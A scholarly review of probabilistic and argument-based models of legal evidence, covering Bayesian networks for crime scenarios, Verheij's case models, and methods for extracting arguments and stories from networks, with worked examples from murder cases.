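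The event "Marjan drugged Leo" is an example of unfolding. Nobody had direct evidence that she drugged him, but the police found empty temazepam strips in the kitchen and a toxicologist found the drug in Leo's blood. The event therefore became a subscenario in which Marjan had access to the drug and gave it to Leo with alcohol, leaving him helpless.

Logic fixes some entries, and Vlek and colleagues chose the rest. The toxicologist expected a person with that much alcohol and temazepam in his blood to be helpless, so they set that probability to 0.99. For other entries, they translated verbal judgements into numbers: "very unlikely" became 0.001, "unlikely" 0.05 and "quite likely" 0.9. They gave each scenario a prior probability of 0.001 to avoid prejudging either suspect, and treated each suspect's statements as less reliable if that suspect was the killer.

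They then entered the evidence in stages:

| Evidence entered so far | Marjan killed Leo | Beekman killed Leo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Beekman's statements | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Marjan's denial | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Police suspicion about the cannabis | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| The false contract and Leo's signature | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Evidence that Marjan drugged Leo | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Blood, autopsy and the body | 0.99 | 0.01 |
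| Waanders's other statements | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| No trail of blood in the hallway | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Beekman had said that Marjan left a trail of blood when she dragged the body to the door. The police easily found other blood in the hallway but no trail, which counted against both his honesty and the story in which she dragged the body. Entering this last piece of evidence moved the odds from about 19 to 1 for Marjan over Beekman to about 3 to 1 for Beekman, a likelihood ratio of roughly 55.

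The conclusion depends heavily on the table entries behind that ratio. Vlek and colleagues demonstrate a sensitivity analysis, which changes a doubtful number to see whether the answer changes, but they apply it to Leo's signature rather than the trail. Varying the probability that he would have signed without being drugged from 0.1 to 0.5 left the answer the same to two decimal places. The starting figures for the signature are also uncertain, since the text gives 0.9 if Leo was drugged and 0.3 if he was not, while the printed table gives 0.6 and 0.1.

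The result agrees with Crombag and Israëls, but their book was one of only two sources for the model, and the other was based on it. It is also not known who killed Leo. The study shows that the method can represent a complicated case, but not that it finds the right killer.

The network also departs from its own idiom, which requires exactly one scenario to be true. Two scenarios with priors of 0.001 cannot satisfy that rule, and Vlek and colleagues allowed for the possibility that neither was true. To keep the model manageable, they left out a possible motive involving bank fraud. They assumed that investigators had already found the scenarios, and they say that a scenario is difficult to change once it is in the network. They also worry that an elaborate network could look objective to people who did not see its makers choose the numbers.

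Bex had analysed the same case with the hybrid theory, and his diagram of the events around Leo's death was almost identical to that part of the network. The network can give less weight to Waanders, who kept changing her statements, than to the more reliable bookkeeper who drew up the contract. But a critic using the hybrid theory can argue against the link between two events, whereas in the network they have to change an arrow or a number. Vlek (2016), in *When stories and numbers meet in court*, later suggested that a Bayesian network is far more than is needed to keep people from believing a good story over a true one.

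### Good stories and legal facts

The 2014 method gave each scenario node a plausibility but did not represent the other qualities of a good story. In *Representing the quality of crime scenarios in a Bayesian network* (2015), Vlek, Prakken and colleagues added completeness and consistency. For completeness, the analyst chooses a story scheme and fills in any missing parts. If the story is that Jane stabbed Mark and he died, the analyst might add a fight as the reason. Every story in the network is then complete, so completeness cannot be used to choose between them. For consistency, a constraint node gives a probability of zero to any story whose events contradict each other, such as Jane leaving both by car and on foot.

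They also looked at the plausibility of single events. In Jane's version, Mark hit her, she dropped the knife, and he fell on it and died. An analyst can judge how likely such a fall is overall, but the table needs its probability if the scenario is false. The conversion is

P(event | scenario false) = (P(event) − P(scenario)) / P(scenario false)

For the earlier example, this gives (0.28 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.2. The calculation is also a check, because a negative answer means the analyst has made the whole story more probable than one of its parts. Vlek and colleagues suggest probabilities below 0.01 both for falling on the knife and for dying from such a fall. The prior probability of Jane's story must then be below 1 in 10,000.

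If a scenario is true, all its events happened, so proving an event divides the scenario's probability by the event's probability. Proving an event with a probability of 0.5 doubles the scenario's probability, while proving one with a probability of 0.005 multiplies it by 200. A policeman who saw Mark fall on the knife therefore helps Jane far more than one who confirms that she had a knife. Vlek and colleagues use the term "evidential gap" only for an implausible event without support, a narrower meaning than in the hybrid theory. They intended these measures partly for written reports about a network. In Vlek's view, the judge or jury still decides how much the quality of a story should count.

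A probable story may still lack one of the legal conditions of a crime, so *Building a Stronger Case* (van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2024) adds a legal layer to the story and evidence layers. In its idiom for murder, the probability of murder is 1 if the suspect killed the victim, intended to do so and planned it, and 0 otherwise. Its idiom for complicity requires that someone else committed the murder and that the suspect helped or provided the means. Rules connect the story to these conditions, for example by counting shooting someone with a Sten gun as intent.

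They applied the idioms to the Wamel killing, using Sander's first statement that Francis was at the barns, his later denial, or both.

| Testimony from Sander | Murder by Francis | Complicity by Francis |
|---|---|---|
| First statement only | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Later statement only | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.41 |

When both statements are included, van Leeuwen and colleagues consider neither crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. But the two probabilities add up to 1 in every row, so the network leaves almost no doubt that Francis committed one of the crimes. This is because luring Kevin to the barn counts as helping whoever shot him, and the rule for that step allows no uncertainty. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers may well disagree about such a rule. They chose the probabilities themselves without consulting a legal expert, so the figures only illustrate how the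 layers work.

### Generated stories and separate models

The idioms help only after somebody has thought of the scenarios. *Probabilistic Abductive Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies in Crime Investigation* (Keppens, Shen and Schafer, 2005) had already described a program that generates them. Its knowledge base contains fragments of cause and effect, each with probabilities. One fragment links small haemorrhages in a victim's eyes to an examiner finding them. The program works backwards from the evidence to possible causes, then forwards from those causes to other evidence that investigators might find, and turns the result into a Bayesian network. Its scenarios are combinations of causes and events, without a scenario node to make them coherent.

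The program suggests what to investigate next. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ P(h) log P(h), which is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally probable. For each possible test, it calculates the average entropy that would remain, weighting each result by its probability. In an invented case, a man is found hanged and the hypotheses are homicide, suicide and accident. After a drug test finds an anaesthetic, analysing the knot would reduce the remaining uncertainty by 29% on average, examining the body by 19%, and checking his eyes for haemorrhages not at all.

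Keppens and colleagues made up these probabilities as an illustration and warn against using the rule to evaluate evidence in court. They also assume that different causes of the same effect act independently, which they call a strong assumption. The program can produce combinations that a tired detective would overlook, but it cannot produce a scenario in which Adam polished the cabinet unless someone has given it a fragment about polishing.

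Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging*, use separate models for the prosecution and the defence instead of a single network. Each model has its own variables and causal assumptions. The judge or juror gives each model a prior, then updates its weight according to how probable the facts are under that model. The overall probability of guilt is the weighted average of the probabilities from the two models.

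In an invented murder trial, the prior weights are 0.8 for the prosecution's model and 0.2 for the defence's. The prosecution's model gives the initial facts a probability of 0.33 and the defence's gives them 0.05, so the weights become 0.964 and 0.036. The models give probabilities of guilt of 0.999 and 0.0014 respectively, so the weighted average probability of guilt is 0.962. It then emerges that the eyewitness failed to pick out the defendant at an identity parade. Another witness admits belonging to a rival gang, and CCTV appears to show the defendant at a cinema. The defence also revises its model to explain the defendant's DNA at the scene. After these changes, the weighted average falls to 0.0003.

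Much of this fall comes from the probability of 0.001 that the fact-finder gives the CCTV evidence under the prosecution's model, which has no explanation for it. Each fact that a side ignores normally gets 0.5, which halves the score of that side's model. This could penalise a defendant for staying silent, although Neil and colleagues allow the fact-finder to adjust for legitimate silence. Revising a model after seeing the evidence also makes its success less impressive than a real prediction.

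A combined network gives 0.0028 for the same case, which is nine times higher, but both figures clearly support acquittal. Neil and colleagues prefer separate models because a combined network needs extra nodes to switch between the sides' assumptions, which makes it harder to read and change. In their 2013 paper, Vlek and colleagues favoured one network because rival stories share events, and keeping the numbers equal across several models is laborious. Separate models suit sides that disagree about how the world works, but they have the same trouble with missing alternatives, since the averaging assumes that exactly one model is true. Neil and colleagues accept this limitation, offer little guidance on choosing the prior weights, and say that their example is far from a serious validation.

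### Events and identity

Di Bello's *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* (2026) raises an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. In *State v. Evans*, a Connecticut case, the prosecution said that Evans shot Reginald May outside May's flat in July 2017. A video showed a man getting out of a dark SUV, walking towards the building and returning four minutes later. May's brother and girlfriend identified the man as Evans, who owned a similar vehicle. The police later found the gun in a nature area, near a mast that Evans's phone had connected to the day after the shooting.

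A simple network treats these as five independent signs of guilt. Illustrative likelihood ratios of 3, 5, 4, 2 and 2 multiply to 240, which raises a 1% prior probability of guilt to about 71%. But the identifications incriminate Evans only in combination with the video, which shows what the man did but not who he was. Likewise, a gun in a park and Evans's phone being near a park incriminate him only if it was the same park.

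The natural inference is that if the man in the video was near the scene, and Evans is that man, then Evans was near the scene. This inference substitutes "Evans" for "the man in the video", but each node in a standard network stands for a whole statement, with no separate parts for a person and what he did. Defining "Evans was near the scene" as the conjunction of the other two statements fails because Evans could have been nearby without appearing in the video.

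In one reply that Di Bello considers, an analyst hard-codes the connection by making "Evans was near" certain if Evans is the man and the man was near, impossible if Evans is the man and the man was elsewhere, and otherwise equal in probability to a base rate. Suppose the base rate, the probability that the man was near and the probability that Evans is the man are all 0.01. Raising only the probability that Evans is the man to 0.9 leaves the probability that Evans was near at 0.01. Raising only the probability that the man was near to 0.99 gives 0.02, and raising both gives 0.89. A standard network can therefore reproduce the way the two kinds of evidence reinforce each other.

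The network lacks the general rule. The analyst has to write another table for "Evans fired the gun" and another for "Evans dumped it", and nothing in the network ensures that the tables all follow the same logic. Di Bello concludes that modelling such cases needs a richer language. Two of the methods above already have part of such a language. Van Leeuwen and colleagues write their legal idioms with placeholders for the suspect and the victim, and Keppens and colleagues do the same in their fragments. Both methods replace the placeholders with particular people before calculating, so the general rule guides the construction of the network but is not part of it. The objection is therefore strong against treating networks as a full account of legal reasoning, but weaker against using a carefully built network to calculate.

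### More numbers than anyone has

The older objection is that a whole case needs far more probabilities than anyone has data for, even when logic determines half of the probabilities in each event's table. No database records how often people sign false contracts after being drugged, let alone how often this happens when the rest of a particular murder story is false.

Subjective Bayesians reply that probabilities were never meant to be frequencies taken from data. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (2026) describes a subjective probability as a transparent statement of what a decision-maker knows, not an arbitrary number. This answers the charge that such numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't show that they are well founded. Di Bello points out that one cannot tell from the model alone whether the evidence supports its probabilities.

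Changing who makes these choices doesn't help much either. Mackor would have judges rather than experts model the whole case, but *What Goes Around Comes Around* (2026) argues that the same disputable choices remain when a judge builds the model. Sensitivity analysis is more useful because it shows which guesses matter. It has to vary the doubtful numbers together, since several small changes can matter jointly even when none matters alone. In the Anjum case, the first numbers to vary would be those for the missing trail of blood.

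Hampson (2026), in *Combatting bayesian criticism*, avoids the problem by turning Bayesian ideas into a checklist of critical questions that judges can use without a formal model. A judge can ask how likely a missing trail would be under each story, but then has to combine the answer with the rest of the evidence by judgement.

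## Can scenarios be ranked without giving numbers?

People can often tell which of two stories is more probable without being able to say by how much. *Proof with and without probabilities* (Verheij, 2017) builds a theory on such comparisons. An analyst lists the possibilities, which Verheij calls cases, and ranks them from most to least preferred. The list and the ranking determine which arguments hold and which scenarios are plausible. An analyst can derive the ranking from probabilities if they are available, but the theory doesn't require them.

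### Cases and arguments

A case model is a finite set of cases with a preference ordering. Each case is a logical statement, usually a conjunction such as "Adam took the cup and the fingerprint is his". A case can't contradict itself, and no two cases can be true together. The ordering has to compare every pair of cases, though it allows ties. It also has to be transitive, which means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Verheij's *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments* contrasts cases, which may leave questions open, with the fully specified worlds that many logics use.

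An argument here consists of premises and a conclusion, and it can be valid in three ways. In the table, a case "fits" a statement if the statement follows logically from the case.

| Kind of validity | In terms of cases | In terms of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Some case fits both the premises and the conclusion | The premises and conclusion together have a probability above 0 |
| Conclusive | The argument is coherent, and every case that fits the premises also fits the conclusion | The conclusion has a probability of 1 given the premises |
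| Presumptively valid | A top-ranked case among those that fit the premises also fits the conclusion | A most probable case among those that fit the premises also fits the conclusion |

Every conclusive argument is presumptively valid, and every presumptively valid argument is coherent. Only presumptive validity depends on the ranking.

To get the probabilities in the last column, the analyst gives each case a positive number consistent with the ranking, then divides each number by the total so that they add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of all the cases that fit it. Verheij proves that the two columns agree for any numbers consistent with the ranking.

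### A witness and a DNA match

In Verheij's main numerical example, a witness claims to have seen the suspect commit the crime, and later a DNA profile matches the suspect's.

| Case | Suspect | Witness | DNA match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innocent | No | Left open | 0.4 |
| 2 | Guilty | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| 3 | Innocent | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| 4 | Guilty | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |

Before any evidence comes in, Case 1 ranks highest, so innocence is presumptively valid. This is how the model represents the presumption of innocence. The probability of innocence is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

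The witness's statement rules out Case 1. Case 2 now ranks highest, which makes guilt presumptively valid, and

P(guilty | witness) = (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3

Guilt is not yet conclusive, because Case 3 also fits the evidence. The DNA match leaves only Case 4, so guilt becomes conclusive and its probability rises to 1.

Bayes' theorem gives the same two-thirds. The prior odds of guilt are 2 to 3, and the witness's statement is three times as probable if the suspect is guilty, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1. But the two-thirds depends on the numbers Verheij chose. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.48, 0.015 and 0.005 fit the same ranking but make guilt 97% probable given the statement. The ranking alone shows only that guilt is more probable than innocence given the statement.

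The suspect's guilt is certain at the end because no case in the list combines innocence with a DNA match. A false match is therefore impossible in the model. If the analyst added a fifth case in which the laboratory mixed up its samples and the suspect is innocent, the match would no longer be conclusive evidence of guilt.

### Attack, plausibility and doubt

Verheij defines attack through the same cases. A new circumstance defeats a presumptively valid argument if adding it to the premises makes the argument no longer presumptively valid. The circumstance is rebutting if the opposite conclusion then becomes presumptively valid, and undercutting if it does not. It is also excluding if the argument is no longer coherent with the added premise. In the four-case example, the witness's statement rebuts the presumption of innocence.

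In his example of undercutting, a witness places the suspect at the crime scene. In the higher-ranked of two cases, the witness is right and the suspect was there. In the other, the witness is misguided, and the case doesn't specify where the suspect was. If we learn that the witness was misguided, only the second case remains, so we can't conclude whether the suspect was at the scene.

An attack can also block a longer argument at a later step while leaving the earlier one intact. Suppose evidence supports guilt and guilt supports punishment. Both steps hold in the top-ranked case. One lower-ranked case contains a ground of justification and no punishment, and another contains an alibi and no guilt. Adding the justification to the premises blocks the step to punishment but leaves guilt presumptively valid. If the alibi is added instead, both steps are blocked.

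The undercutting example works only because the case of the misguided witness leaves open whether the suspect was at the scene. Suppose the analyst splits that case into one where he was there and one where he was not. If the first ranks at least as high as the second, the argument for his presence still holds. If it ranks lower, the witness's mistake becomes a rebutting circumstance. Either way, the mistake no longer undercuts the argument. Oddly, the original two-case model also gives both "the suspect was there" and "the suspect was not there" a probability of 0 once the witness turns out to be misguided. Verheij acknowledges that his extended probabilities can behave like this for statements that the cases leave open. In the fingerprint network described earlier, by contrast, a laboratory mix-up returned the hypothesis to its prior probability of 0.2.

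Verheij renames the three kinds of validity when applying them to scenarios. A scenario is coherent given the evidence if the argument from the evidence to the scenario is coherent. It is plausible if that argument is presumptively valid, and beyond a reasonable doubt if the argument is conclusive. The hybrid theory of stories and arguments treats plausibility as separate from the evidence. Verheij can also express that notion, by asking whether the scenario is presumptively valid without any premises.

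A scenario is complete if, together with the evidence, it forms a presumptively valid conclusion that cannot be made more specific without losing that validity. If the top-ranked case that fits the evidence of a murder contains a victim, an intention to kill and premeditation, a scenario with only the victim and the intention is incomplete. The case serves as a story scheme, so a scenario without a motive still counts as complete if the analyst forgot to include one in the case.

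Defining proof as conclusiveness avoids the need to choose a threshold such as 95%. Doubt is reasonable as long as some case fits the evidence but not the scenario. That case can be just that the suspect is not guilty and something else happened, so the defence doesn't have to supply a full story. Any other doubt concerns the model itself. In an earlier paper, Verheij imagines a robbery suspect whose guilt seems certain until it emerges that he was in surgery at the time and had confessed to protect his twin brother. No case in the model included the twin, so the police have to change the model instead of updating it with the new evidence.

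### A model that grows

Verheij uses Alfred Hitchcock's film *To Catch a Thief* to show how a model develops during an investigation. New burglaries on the French Riviera resemble those of a former burglar, Robie. The police consider two possibilities, that Robie is the thief and that he is not, and favour the first after he escapes from them. Robie sets a trap for the real thief, and a man named Foussard dies when he falls from a roof in the fight that follows. The police drop the first possibility and split the second in two, that Foussard was the thief and that someone else was. Robie then points out that Foussard had a wooden leg. Foussard's daughter is later caught in the act, confesses and reveals where the jewellery is. Once the police find it there, no rival possibility remains.

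The finished model has seven cases. Four combine a hypothesis with the evidence that fits it, and three cover ways the investigation could have gone differently, such as Robie not escaping. The case with Robie as the thief ranks highest. The true case ranks above only two others, but it is the only one left after the evidence eliminates the rest.

Much of this elimination depends on which combinations of events the cases leave out. No case includes both Robie as the thief and a fight on the roof, so the fight clears him completely, although a guilty Robie could have staged it. The model also reflects hindsight. After the wooden leg rules out Foussard, three cases remain, and the one with his daughter as the thief ranks highest. By Verheij's definitions, her guilt and her future confession are therefore presumptively valid before anyone has caught her.

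### The top-ranked case and the probable conclusion

Verheij's *On Coherent Arguments and Their Inferential Roles* connects presumptive validity with inference to the best explanation, but allows several explanations to tie for best. When they tie, two conclusions can each be presumptively valid without being jointly valid, and one can even be the negation of the other. Suppose "Adam took the cup" and "the caretaker took the cup" tie for best, and only one person can have taken it. Each conclusion is presumptively valid, but the two together are not coherent. "Adam did not take the cup" is also presumptively valid, because it follows from the caretaker having taken it.

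Verheij accepts this departure from the usual rule for combining conclusions and relates it to the lottery paradox. In a large lottery, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. In case models, this problem arises only when cases tie for the highest rank among those that fit the evidence. If one case ranks highest, every presumptively valid conclusion follows from it, so the conclusions are valid together.

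A single winner can still be improbable. Here is an illustration derived from the definitions, not an example of Verheij's:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Adam took the cup | 0.4 |
| The caretaker took the cup | 0.3 |
| A burglar took the cup | 0.3 |

Adam's guilt is presumptively valid because his case ranks highest, yet he is probably innocent. The conclusion that he did not take the cup has a probability of 0.6 but is not presumptively valid. The two standards differ because presumptive validity depends on the single best case, whereas the probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of all the cases that fit it. If the analyst merges the last two cases into "someone else took the cup", the merged case has a probability of 0.6 and ranks first, even without any new evidence.

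*Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* (Verheij, 2019) shows the same effect in its model of how the Dutch court of appeal reasoned when it found Ed Lourens guilty of killing Jenny Lourens. He had said that a robber jumped out of the bushes. At one stage, a known criminal, Perry Sultan, and an unknown robber tie as alternative killers, with illustrative probabilities of 20% each. In the final model, Sultan's 20% is spread over five cases of 4%. Each ranks below the unknown robber's single case, even though the two hypotheses are still equally probable before the evidence is considered.

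In *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments*, Verheij proves that presumptive validity can match a probability threshold. If α is the largest number of cases tied at any one rank, a conclusion built from the cases is presumptively valid exactly when its probability given the premises is above 1/(α + 1). Without ties, the threshold is one half. However, the theorem requires each case's number to be more than α + 1 times the sum of all the lower-ranked ones. For the ranking in the DNA example, probabilities of 0.675, 0.225, 0.075 and 0.025 would meet this condition. In the example with Adam, α is 2, so his 0.4 would have to exceed 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is impossible for a probability.

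Suitable numbers, spaced far enough apart, exist for every ranking, but an analyst's actual degrees of belief may be closer together. Someone who has only a ranking therefore can't assume that a presumptively valid conclusion is probable.

A ranking also doesn't show how probable the lower-ranked explanations are. In one of Verheij's examples, smoke comes from a house, and a lit fireplace ranks above a fire as the explanation. He gives the fireplace a probability of 90% once there is smoke, which leaves 10% for a fire. The ranking would be the same if the probability of a fire were 49% or 0.1%, but a neighbour deciding whether to call the fire brigade would want to know that probability.

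### Where the cases and their order come from

The 2017 paper offers no systematic way to build a case model, and Verheij warns that realistic examples may produce more cases than anyone can handle. His Simonshaven study, which he describes as the first application to a real case in its full complexity, builds the model by splitting cases. For example, the police found a pit near the scene that might have connected Sultan to the killing. Verheij splits the Sultan case into one version where the pit is suitable for a long stay and one where it is not. The pit was unsuitable, which eliminates the first version and so removes part of the Sultan hypothesis's weight, and further findings remove the rest.

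The final model has 14 cases, although its 36 statements of evidence could be true or false in about 69 billion combinations. The number stays small because each finding against a hypothesis splits off one case, which Verheij doesn't develop further. The drawback is that the model treats nearly all the other combinations as impossible. Its only case with Lourens as the killer includes every item of evidence, so in the model, if he is guilty, he was certain to leave three cigarette butts beside the body and later remain silent.

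The order in which evidence enters the model also matters. The court discussed Lourens's wounds and poor health after it had dealt with the alternatives. The model had already excluded those alternatives by then, so Verheij had to go back to an earlier stage to show the effect of this evidence, which doesn't appear in the final 14 cases. He took the exclusions from the court's decision and chose a ranking to fit them. The model can therefore show what the court assumed, but not that the assumptions were right. Verheij lists the origin of the ranking as an open question.

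In *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Methods for Analyzing Evidential Reasoning*, Van Leeuwen and Verheij apply a three-step procedure to the killing for which Pascal F. was convicted. They first draw a diagram in which each new item of evidence creates, shrinks or removes a possibility. They then collect the hypotheses from the diagram, and finally join each hypothesis with the evidence coherent with it, which gives seven cases. They found the diagram easy to draw, but it was harder to extract the cases and the ranking from it.

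In some settings, existing records could supply part of a model. *Correct Grounded Reasoning with Presumptive Arguments* allows rankings based on frequencies, and *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (2022) interprets the order as relative likelihood. A chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses past court decisions as the cases, which suits arguments about how the law applies to a new dispute. Neither frequencies nor past decisions help much with an unusual murder. *Presumptive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Setting* (2023) instead changes the logic, defining counterparts of the three kinds of validity in a logic where a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

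Van Leeuwen and Verheij could not see how to include quantitative data in a model that only ranks scenarios. For example, a DNA profile shared by one person in a thousand could lead to the same ranking as a profile shared by one in a billion.

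## How can a Bayesian network be turned back into arguments and stories?

A Bayesian network can use the quantitative data that a ranking leaves out, but it outputs a number, and a judge needs reasons. Fenton and Neil have argued that Bayesian calculations need no more explanation than the circuits in a pocket calculator. Vlek, Prakken and colleagues, in *Extracting scenarios from a Bayesian network as explanations for legal evidence*, agree that a network can serve as a calculator, but think that a judge learns little about the case from its result alone.

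### An argument from five nodes

Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, use a small criminal case to show how to get arguments out of a network. It has five variables:

| Variable | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| The suspect had a motive | 0.05 |
| The suspect has an identical twin | 0.01 |
| A psychologist reports a motive | 0.6 with a motive, 0.1 without |
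| The suspect committed the crime | 0.5 with a motive, 0.01 without |
| The DNA matches | 1 if the suspect is guilty or has a twin, otherwise one in a million |

The first phase builds a support graph, which shows every route by which evidence could affect a chosen variable, here the suspect's guilt. The algorithm checks the variable's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. In this case, the motive, the DNA match and the twin can therefore support guilt. The algorithm then repeats the search from each of these, which adds the psychologist's report as possible support for the motive.

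A list of forbidden variables stops the search from going in circles. It also stops the algorithm from using the twin to support the match and the match to support guilt. Each step looks reasonable, since a twin makes a match more probable and a match makes guilt more probable, but together they would turn the twin into evidence of guilt. The algorithm instead links the twin directly to guilt, so that the twin can explain the match away.

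The support graph doesn't depend on the observed evidence, so an analyst can reuse it when new evidence comes in. Each variable appears once in this example, but a variable may appear many times if a network has several routes between the same variables. The support graph for a network of n variables has at most n × 2ⁿ nodes.

In the second phase, the analyst enters the evidence and removes the branches that contain none. For each remaining variable, the method calculates how strongly the evidence supports "true" and "false", and the stronger conclusion defeats the weaker. The report is six times as probable with a motive as without one, so the method concludes that there was a motive. It then combines the motive and the match into an argument for guilt. The tables give these results for different sets of evidence:

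| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.5% |
| Report | 4.1 | 13% |
| Report and match | 409 | 94% |
| Report, match and a known twin | 4.1 | 13% |

The twin's existence completely cancels the match's value as evidence. If an investigator knew only about the twin, guilt and innocence would be equally well supported, and neither argument would hold.

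The last row also shows that the conclusion can depend on the measure of strength. Timmer and colleagues allow either the likelihood ratio or the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio gives an argument for guilt, because the evidence has made guilt more probable than it was, while the posterior odds give an argument for innocence, because guilt is still improbable. A judge who sees only the diagram could easily mistake the argument for guilt for a finding that the suspect is probably guilty.

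This method puts all the reasons for and against a conclusion in one argument, whereas ordinary theories of argument put them in separate ones. The reader should understand the combined argument as "the conclusion holds because of, or despite, these premises". The method doesn't use undercutting, so the final argument lists the motive, the match and the twin side by side, without showing that the twin has made the match worthless.

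The same problem appears in a real civil case about a car crash. The passenger said that the driver had lost control while speeding through a bend, and the driver said that the drunk passenger had pulled the handbrake. The extracted argument is that the driver was not speeding, with a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Tyre marks that suggested slowing contribute a factor of 3.5, and the skid contributes 0.8 because the handbrake explains most but not all of it. The diagram shows "loss of control" as a premise for "not speeding", although losing control is evidence of speeding. The version with posterior odds labels the skid itself as false, which must be a mistake, since its probability in the text is 1.

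### Stories from a network

Vlek and colleagues' 2014 method produces a story instead. The analyst labels each variable as an initiating state, a goal, an action or a consequence, and chooses the variables that matter most for the verdict. The program finds the most probable combination of values for those variables, given the evidence. It then works backwards, choosing the actions that best explain the consequences, the goals that best explain the actions, and the initiating states that best explain the goals.

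In their example, a burglar has broken a window, X's fingerprints are on the windowsill, and the stolen goods are in Y's home. The most probable combination is that X broke the window and stole the goods. The program adds that Y stole goods too, because this explains where they were found. In the full story, X and Y are friends, X has no money and wants to steal, X breaks the window, and both of them take things. Y has no goal, but the program accepts the story because a story needs only one goal in total, not one for each person.

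The story may not be the most probable one, because the program measures how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e by P(e | h) / P(e), which leaves out h's prior probability. Suppose one goal has a prior of 0.001 and makes the actions 90% probable, while another has a prior of 0.1 and makes them 50% probable. The program ranks the first goal higher, although the second is more than fifty times as probable given the actions.

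Vlek, Prakken and colleagues (2016), in *A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios*, replaced the single story with a report on all the scenarios in the network. For each scenario, the report has three parts:

1. The story in words, with its prior and posterior probability.
2. The support from each item of evidence and from all the evidence together, expressed in words.
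3. Any event or connection with a probability of 0.01 or less, and whether evidence supports it.

The measure of support is the scenario's posterior probability divided by its prior. A result between 1 and 10 counts as weak support, up to 100 as moderate, up to 1,000 as strong, and anything higher as very strong. Results below 1 count as attacks, graded on a matching scale.

They tested the format on a Dutch case in which a court convicted a man of helping a killer move a body and an appeal court acquitted him. His DNA was on the body, but he had often stayed at the cannabis plantation that the killer and the victim were involved in.

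| Scenario | Prior | Posterior | Combined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect helped to carry the body | 0.001 | 0.53 | Strong support |
| The killer acted alone, and the DNA came from a couch | 0.001 | 0.12 | Strong support |
| The killer acted alone and used a blanket the suspect had slept under | 0.001 | 0.29 | Strong support |

A posterior of 0.53 fits the acquittal. However, Vlek and colleagues themselves chose the probabilities, partly by assigning numbers to the appeal court's reasoning, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the method.

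The verbal labels hide what the appeal was about. Each item of evidence has the same label in all three scenarios. The DNA match, for example, is "moderate evidence to support" each of them. In the network's table, the match has a probability of 0.99 if the suspect carried the body, 0.9 if the killer used the blanket, and 0.1 if the DNA had to get there some other way from the plantation. The match therefore counts heavily against the couch scenario but hardly against the blanket scenario. The report lists the match as evidence that distinguishes between the scenarios, but does not show which scenario it favours. A likelihood ratio for each pair of scenarios would show this.

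The scale also rules out "very strong" support for any scenario with a prior of 0.001, because such a scenario can become at most 1,000 times more probable. Vlek and colleagues recommend that prior when nothing better is available. The method works only on networks built with their scenario idioms.

### From arguments to a network

Translation in the other direction, from arguments to networks, could help people build networks. Experts on a subject are often more comfortable with arguments, while the people who can build networks may know little about the subject. *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network* (Bex and Renooij, 2016) proposes deriving constraints on a network from arguments about the same problem. An analyst can use the constraints to check an existing network or start a new one.

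An argument doesn't determine which way the arrows in a Bayesian network should point. The argument about the missing cup runs from the neighbour's statement to Adam's presence at the back door, but his presence would be a cause of the statement, so a causal arrow runs the opposite way. In *Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments*, Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2018) use the causal information in legal arguments to construct the whole graph automatically and to constrain some of its probabilities. In *Information graphs and their use for Bayesian network graph construction*, Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2021) extend the approach and identify assumptions under which a computer can construct an initial graph without help.

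These constraints are qualitative. If the neighbour's statement supports Adam's presence, it must be more probable if he was there than if he wasn't. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 satisfy this condition, with a likelihood ratio of 3, but so do 0.6 and 0.0006, with a ratio of 1,000. Someone still has to supply the numbers, so Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation*, also use arguments to record why the makers of a network designed it as they did and where they disagreed.

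### Scoring the arguments separately

The arguments that Timmer and colleagues extract don't show how much each premise contributes. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues try to solve this by following each path from the evidence to the conclusion and scoring it by how far it shifts the odds. Their program then describes the strongest paths in words. An earlier version of the approach appeared in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021).

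Separate scores are misleading when paths interact. In an example from Sevilla and colleagues, A and B are each true with a probability of one half, and C is true exactly when both are. The odds of C start at 1 to 3, and learning that either A or B is true triples them. Multiplying the two effects gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, but if A and B are both true, C is certain. The program therefore compares the combined effect of several paths with the product of their separate effects. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it presents the paths as a single argument. The DNA match and the twin would need to be presented this way, since the likelihood ratio is about 100 for the match alone, 1 for the twin alone, and 1 for both together.

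The program can present explaining away by contrasting two situations. In a medical network, an abnormal X-ray suggests that the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer. The program first describes what this would usually imply about cancer, then adds that the absence of tuberculosis makes cancer more certain. This lets a reader see the interaction, which was not visible in the single list of premises.

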